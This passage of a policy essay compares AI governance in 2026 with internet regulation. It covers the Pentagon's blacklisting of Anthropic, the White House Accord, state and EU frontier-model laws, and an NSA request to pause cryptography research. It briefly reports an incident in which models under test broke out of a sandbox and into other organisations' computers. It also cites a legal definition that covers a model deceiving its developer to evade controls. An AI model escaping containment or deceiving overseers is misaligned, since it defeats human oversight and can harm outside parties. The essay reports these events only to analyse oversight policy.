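Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, adds that the vocabulary itself distorts law, and objects to phrases such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" in accounts of the Hugging Face incident. This is a fair point about blame, although better wording would not have made the models easier to contain. An escape sounds like a natural accident, whereas saying that OpenAI failed to isolate its test identifies who should have prevented it.

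### Why motive does not settle the question

A warning that benefits a company can still be true, but the company's interest makes it weaker evidence. Suppose an AI company would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger were real, and with 60% probability if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. The warning should then multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5. If an inspector with nothing to gain would warn with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the inspector's warning should multiply the odds by 9. Tests by public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute therefore deserve more weight than an executive's essay. Some warnings also go against the industry's interests. For example, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

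The comparison with the internet also serves commercial interests. Section 230 saved platforms from many lawsuits, and Meta still relies on it in court. An AI developer would gain a great deal from similar protection. In 2025 OpenAI compared current AI to the internet but argued that superintelligence was different. Asking who profits therefore can't show which view is right, but it can help identify which parts of a proposal need checking, such as where it sets the threshold.

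### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state can also abuse the power to restrict AI, and in 2026 American courts had to judge whether the US government had done so. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop the terms that barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

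The government went further than cancelling a contract. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Northern District of California, President Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Lin called the government's record justifying these actions "slim". On 27 August she struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both bans.

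A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, the judges held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws, but the courts disagree about why the government acted.

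The military should be able to choose a supplier whose product does what it needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. That justifies buying from another supplier, but not forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement.

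CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

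Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI. It is an imperfect example of special treatment, because officials used procurement laws and wanted fewer restrictions on a model. But the idea that AI is unlike other products helped the government in court by giving judges a reason to defer to the executive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, while Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. Safety researchers use the same facts to argue for outside inspection.

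A licensing agency would give officials more power to punish AI developers than the Pentagon had. A company that loses military contracts can still sell to other customers, but a company without a licence could not release its model at all. An administration could delay the licence of a developer that had refused to help with surveillance and cite safety as the reason.

### Which safeguards answer which danger

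| Danger | Safeguard | How it helps | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for superintelligence spread to ordinary software | Narrow scope | Duties apply only to a few developers or to specified dangerous abilities | Companies may get the line drawn just above their own products |
| Officials use safety powers to punish a developer | Courts | A judge can demand reasons and evidence, and cancel the order | Judges may defer on national security, and business lost during the case may not return |
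| Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Expiry dates | A new majority has to vote for the power again | Legislators may renew it without knowing how officials use it |
| Companies exaggerate or hide dangers to suit themselves | Public reporting | Outsiders can compare a company's warnings with its test results | Companies can redact the most useful evidence, and some details would help attackers |

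Expiry dates and public reporting work much better together. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records under a provision with an expiry date, then renewed it several times. Most of the public did not know until 2013 that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

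Narrow scope helps only if somebody other than the developers sets the threshold and can change it. None of the four safeguards prevents dependence on a few suppliers, so a licensing law would also have to keep compliance costs low enough for new companies to qualify. The dispute over Claude suggests that the law should also list the safety reasons for which an agency may refuse a licence, and forbid the agency to consider whether the developer has accepted a government contract.

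## Have governments treated advanced AI differently from the internet so far?

No Western government requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. But the EU, California and New York have put binding duties on frontier developers, and they acted much sooner than legislators did with social media. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched, whereas it took 18 years to impose general duties on social media. California passed its AI law in 2025. The US federal government has relied mostly on promises from the companies.

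### The White House Accord

The best known of these promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. That summer, models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

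| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
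| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer applies while a company is still training a model, which is earlier than most platform law begins.

The whole structure comes from corporate finance. Banks and other large firms have long separated the staff who run controls from the staff who check those controls, with outside auditors and a board committee above both. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress made much of this compulsory for listed companies through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Financial auditors also follow detailed standards, and a regulator inspects their work.

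AI auditors have no comparable standards yet. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop some, but each must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its own controls. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive the public, and in 1998 it used this power against the web host GeoCities for misleading users about their personal data. It could try to sue an AI company for a false claim about an audit. A promise of "robust" controls is vaguer, so a breach would be harder to prove.

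The record of similar promises is mixed. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was about half of the possible points, though this may understate what the companies did, because they got no credit for work they kept private. Website owners did worse with privacy in the 1990s. In 2000, the FTC found that about 20% of a random sample of sites collecting personal data at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. It asked Congress for a general privacy law, which Congress still has not passed.

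According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The signatories and the president's allies already disagree about how far the Accord goes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

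### The order on terminology

Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which renamed AI in federal documents, on the day he signed the Accord. The order did not change any developer's duties, but it could matter later because it also started work on a new legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft the definition. That period ended on 28 November.

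If Congress adopts a definition as broad as the current one, a law on "Super Intelligence" will need a separate threshold to single out frontier models. Wiley, a Washington law firm, warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal vocabulary could diverge from state laws and international standards. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to Giella.

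### Government tests under secret rules

The administration had already moved further from the internet model on 2 June, when an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The NSA runs the classified tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

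A partial precedent began in 1983, when an NSA centre started rating commercial computer products against security criteria known as the Orange Book. The ratings mattered mainly to companies that wanted to sell to the government, and some evaluations took so long that the product was outdated by the end. But the centre published its criteria, so manufacturers could design products to meet them.

The new scheme is much less open. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials presented it at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

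The June order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Even so, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. He asks which models it covers, who may see the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that could be a serious problem for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models by agreement with their developers.

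A company can legally release a model without taking part in the voluntary scheme, so "licensing" is too strong a legal term for it. But a company that wants federal contracts or fears retaliation may feel unable to refuse. A voluntary scheme with secret rules can therefore put similar pressure on a developer to that of an openly enacted licensing law, without the published criteria and right of appeal that such a law would have.

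### Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a much stronger measure. Their draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections.

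On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. A single objection blocks a bill under this procedure, which senators normally use for uncontroversial bills, so the result shows only that the bill had at least one opponent. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

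At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz promised a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out AI products under relaxed rules. He said he had modelled it on the approach that Congress and President Clinton took to the early internet. That approach also had Democratic support in the 1990s, whereas the dispute over AI now tends to divide the parties. The division isn't complete, since Republicans joined the Senate talks and Democrats have helped write a bill that would limit the states.

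### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year before the Accord, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though better algorithms are already making this threshold less reliable. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

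Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar case might not have to be reported.

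New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline. Large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. As in California, the state's attorney general can sue companies.

The penalties are small by European standards. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the largest of these fines is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows up to 3%, or $300 million. The fines alone would hardly discourage a leading developer from releasing a profitable model, but a state lawsuit would also damage its reputation, and the reports give officials information they would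 otherwise lack.

Neither law requires companies to get approval before a release. The most similar internet-era law is California's 2003 law on data breaches, which also made companies disclose failures, but the duty to assess the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is new.

### Who may regulate: Washington or the states?

Congress could pass a federal law that overrides these state laws, which is known as pre-emption. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws the administration considered too burdensome. The department has since intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself,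 so the government has to persuade judges or Congress.

A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Both plans would have Washington set the rules for the whole country, but OpenAI's would keep many of the duties developers have now.

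Internet law has two precedents. In 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode a stricter California ban on unsolicited email two weeks before the ban was due to start. But Congress never passed a general law on data breaches. Every other state eventually followed California in passing its own, so companies now deal with 50 versions. A single federal law would be simpler for AI companies, but it would be safer than the state laws only if its duties were at least as strong. Overriding the states before Congress has agreed on those duties would leave only voluntary commitments like the Accord.

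### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any American law to treating the most capable models as a special class. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add other models to the class. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so notice can be due long before release.

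Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. It names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Incident reports are due within two to 15 days of a company learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

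Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has also been able to demand information, test models itself and order companies to withdraw them from the market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, partly because the technical standards were late.

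Much of the EU's approach to AI resembles its Digital Services Act, which also places heavier duties on a few large providers. The EU has therefore regulated AI at an early stage, using a model it developed later in the internet's history. The main difference is that the Commission can order a general-purpose model withdrawn because of what it might do.

### China's continuity

China has also regulated AI much as it regulated the internet, but in both cases it has made services meet requirements before launch from the start, as with its website licences. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules mainly control the content a service produces. They don't cover a company's internal research, so a government can require approval for every chatbot and still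 have little control over an unreleased model.

### International bodies without powers

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence, as it did after the Hugging Face incident, but has no power to inspect a company or tell a government what to do. Its reports inform a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others.

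The UN has treated AI and the internet similarly. In 2004 the Secretary-General appointed a working group on internet governance with 40 members, the same number as the UN's AI panel. Its work led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting that has discussed policy since 2006 without making binding rules. The AI panel has to assess scientific evidence, which should make it more useful to regulators than another forum for debate.

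National AI institutes have no close precedent in internet governance. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the EU had formed an international network. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, whereas the first computer emergency response teams dealt mainly with attacks and flaws in software already in use. But the British institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and neither it nor the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has the power to block a release.

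The United States opposes giving international bodies more authority. On 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley. The Clinton White House made much the same argument about electronic commerce in 1997.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In late November 2026, cryptography became a test of whether a government could stop AI companies from making discoveries. On the 30th, Anthropic published four papers about encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The main result, a new attack, does not break the American standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use were more worrying. US officials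 urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

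In the 1970s the same agency tried to restrain academic cryptographers, and its later export controls on encryption failed to stop the knowledge from spreading. Its task is easier this time in one respect, because a request to two companies covers much of the world's most capable AI, whereas the cryptographers were scattered among universities. But a rival with a similar model could find the same weaknesses, perhaps within months. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), arguing for careful disclosure but against slowing the research.

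There is more reason to keep the details private here than with an ordinary software flaw. Companies can often patch a program within the 90 days that researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw, but replacing encryption in banks, satellites and industrial equipment takes years. A 2024 draft timetable from NIST, the US standards agency, ran until 2035. Delaying publication could protect people during the replacement. Pausing the research is harder to justify, because it could leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first.

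The government may also lack the power to compel secrecy. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a compulsory ban on publishing cryptography would probably face a constitutional challenge. For now, security officials and developers are deciding among themselves what to keep secret. OpenAI's 2025 statement recommended close cooperation with the executive branch. This case shows one drawback of such cooperation, which is that outsiders cannot judge whether the restrictions are too strict or too weak.

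### Where practice repeats the internet model

Federal policy in the United States still relies mainly on industry self-regulation, as internet policy did in the 1990s. Companies write the safety standards, choose their own auditors and decide whether to take part in tests. As in the 1990s, the government depends on their cooperation and argues against international rules. One difference is that it now asks companies to control models during training. It also involves security agencies before release, whereas no official tested Netscape's browser or Facebook's news feed before the public could use them.

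State and European laws depart further from internet governance because they bind developers before a catastrophe happens. But like the Digital Services Act, they still leave most of the initial judgement to the company. Only the stalled Senate draft and the AI Act would let officials keep a general-purpose model off a Western market because of its risks.

| Measure | Prior or after-the-fact | Binding or voluntary | Enforcer | Trigger | Internet-era equivalent |
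|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Prior | Voluntary | None; the FTC could act against deception | Training or deploying a frontier model | Yes, privacy self-regulation in the 1990s |
| Terminology order | Neither, as it creates no safety duty | Binding on federal agencies only | The president | Writing an official document | No |
| Federal testing scheme | Prior | Voluntary | None | Planned release of a model with advanced abilities | Partial, the Orange Book |
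| Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board | Both, if passed | Binding, if passed | The board, if passed | Not in force | No |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | Prior, if passed | Binding, if passed | Federal government | Not in force | No |
| California's SB 53 | Both | Binding | State attorney general | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Partial, data breach notices |
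| New York's RAISE Act | Both | Binding from January 2027 | Attorney general and a new state office | Large frontier developers | Partial, data breach notices |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Both | Binding | European Commission | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Yes, but late: the Digital Services Act |
| China's rules for generative AI | Prior | Binding | Chinese internet regulators | Public service that could influence opinion | Yes, website licences |
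| UN scientific panel | Neither, as it only assesses evidence | Advisory | None | Regular reports and special briefs | Partial, the UN working group of 2004 |
| National AI institutes | Prior | Mostly voluntary | None of their own | Agreement with a developer | Partial, emergency response teams |
| NSA request on cryptography | Prior | Voluntary | None | Discovery of weaknesses in encryption | Yes, the NSA's 1970s dispute with academics |
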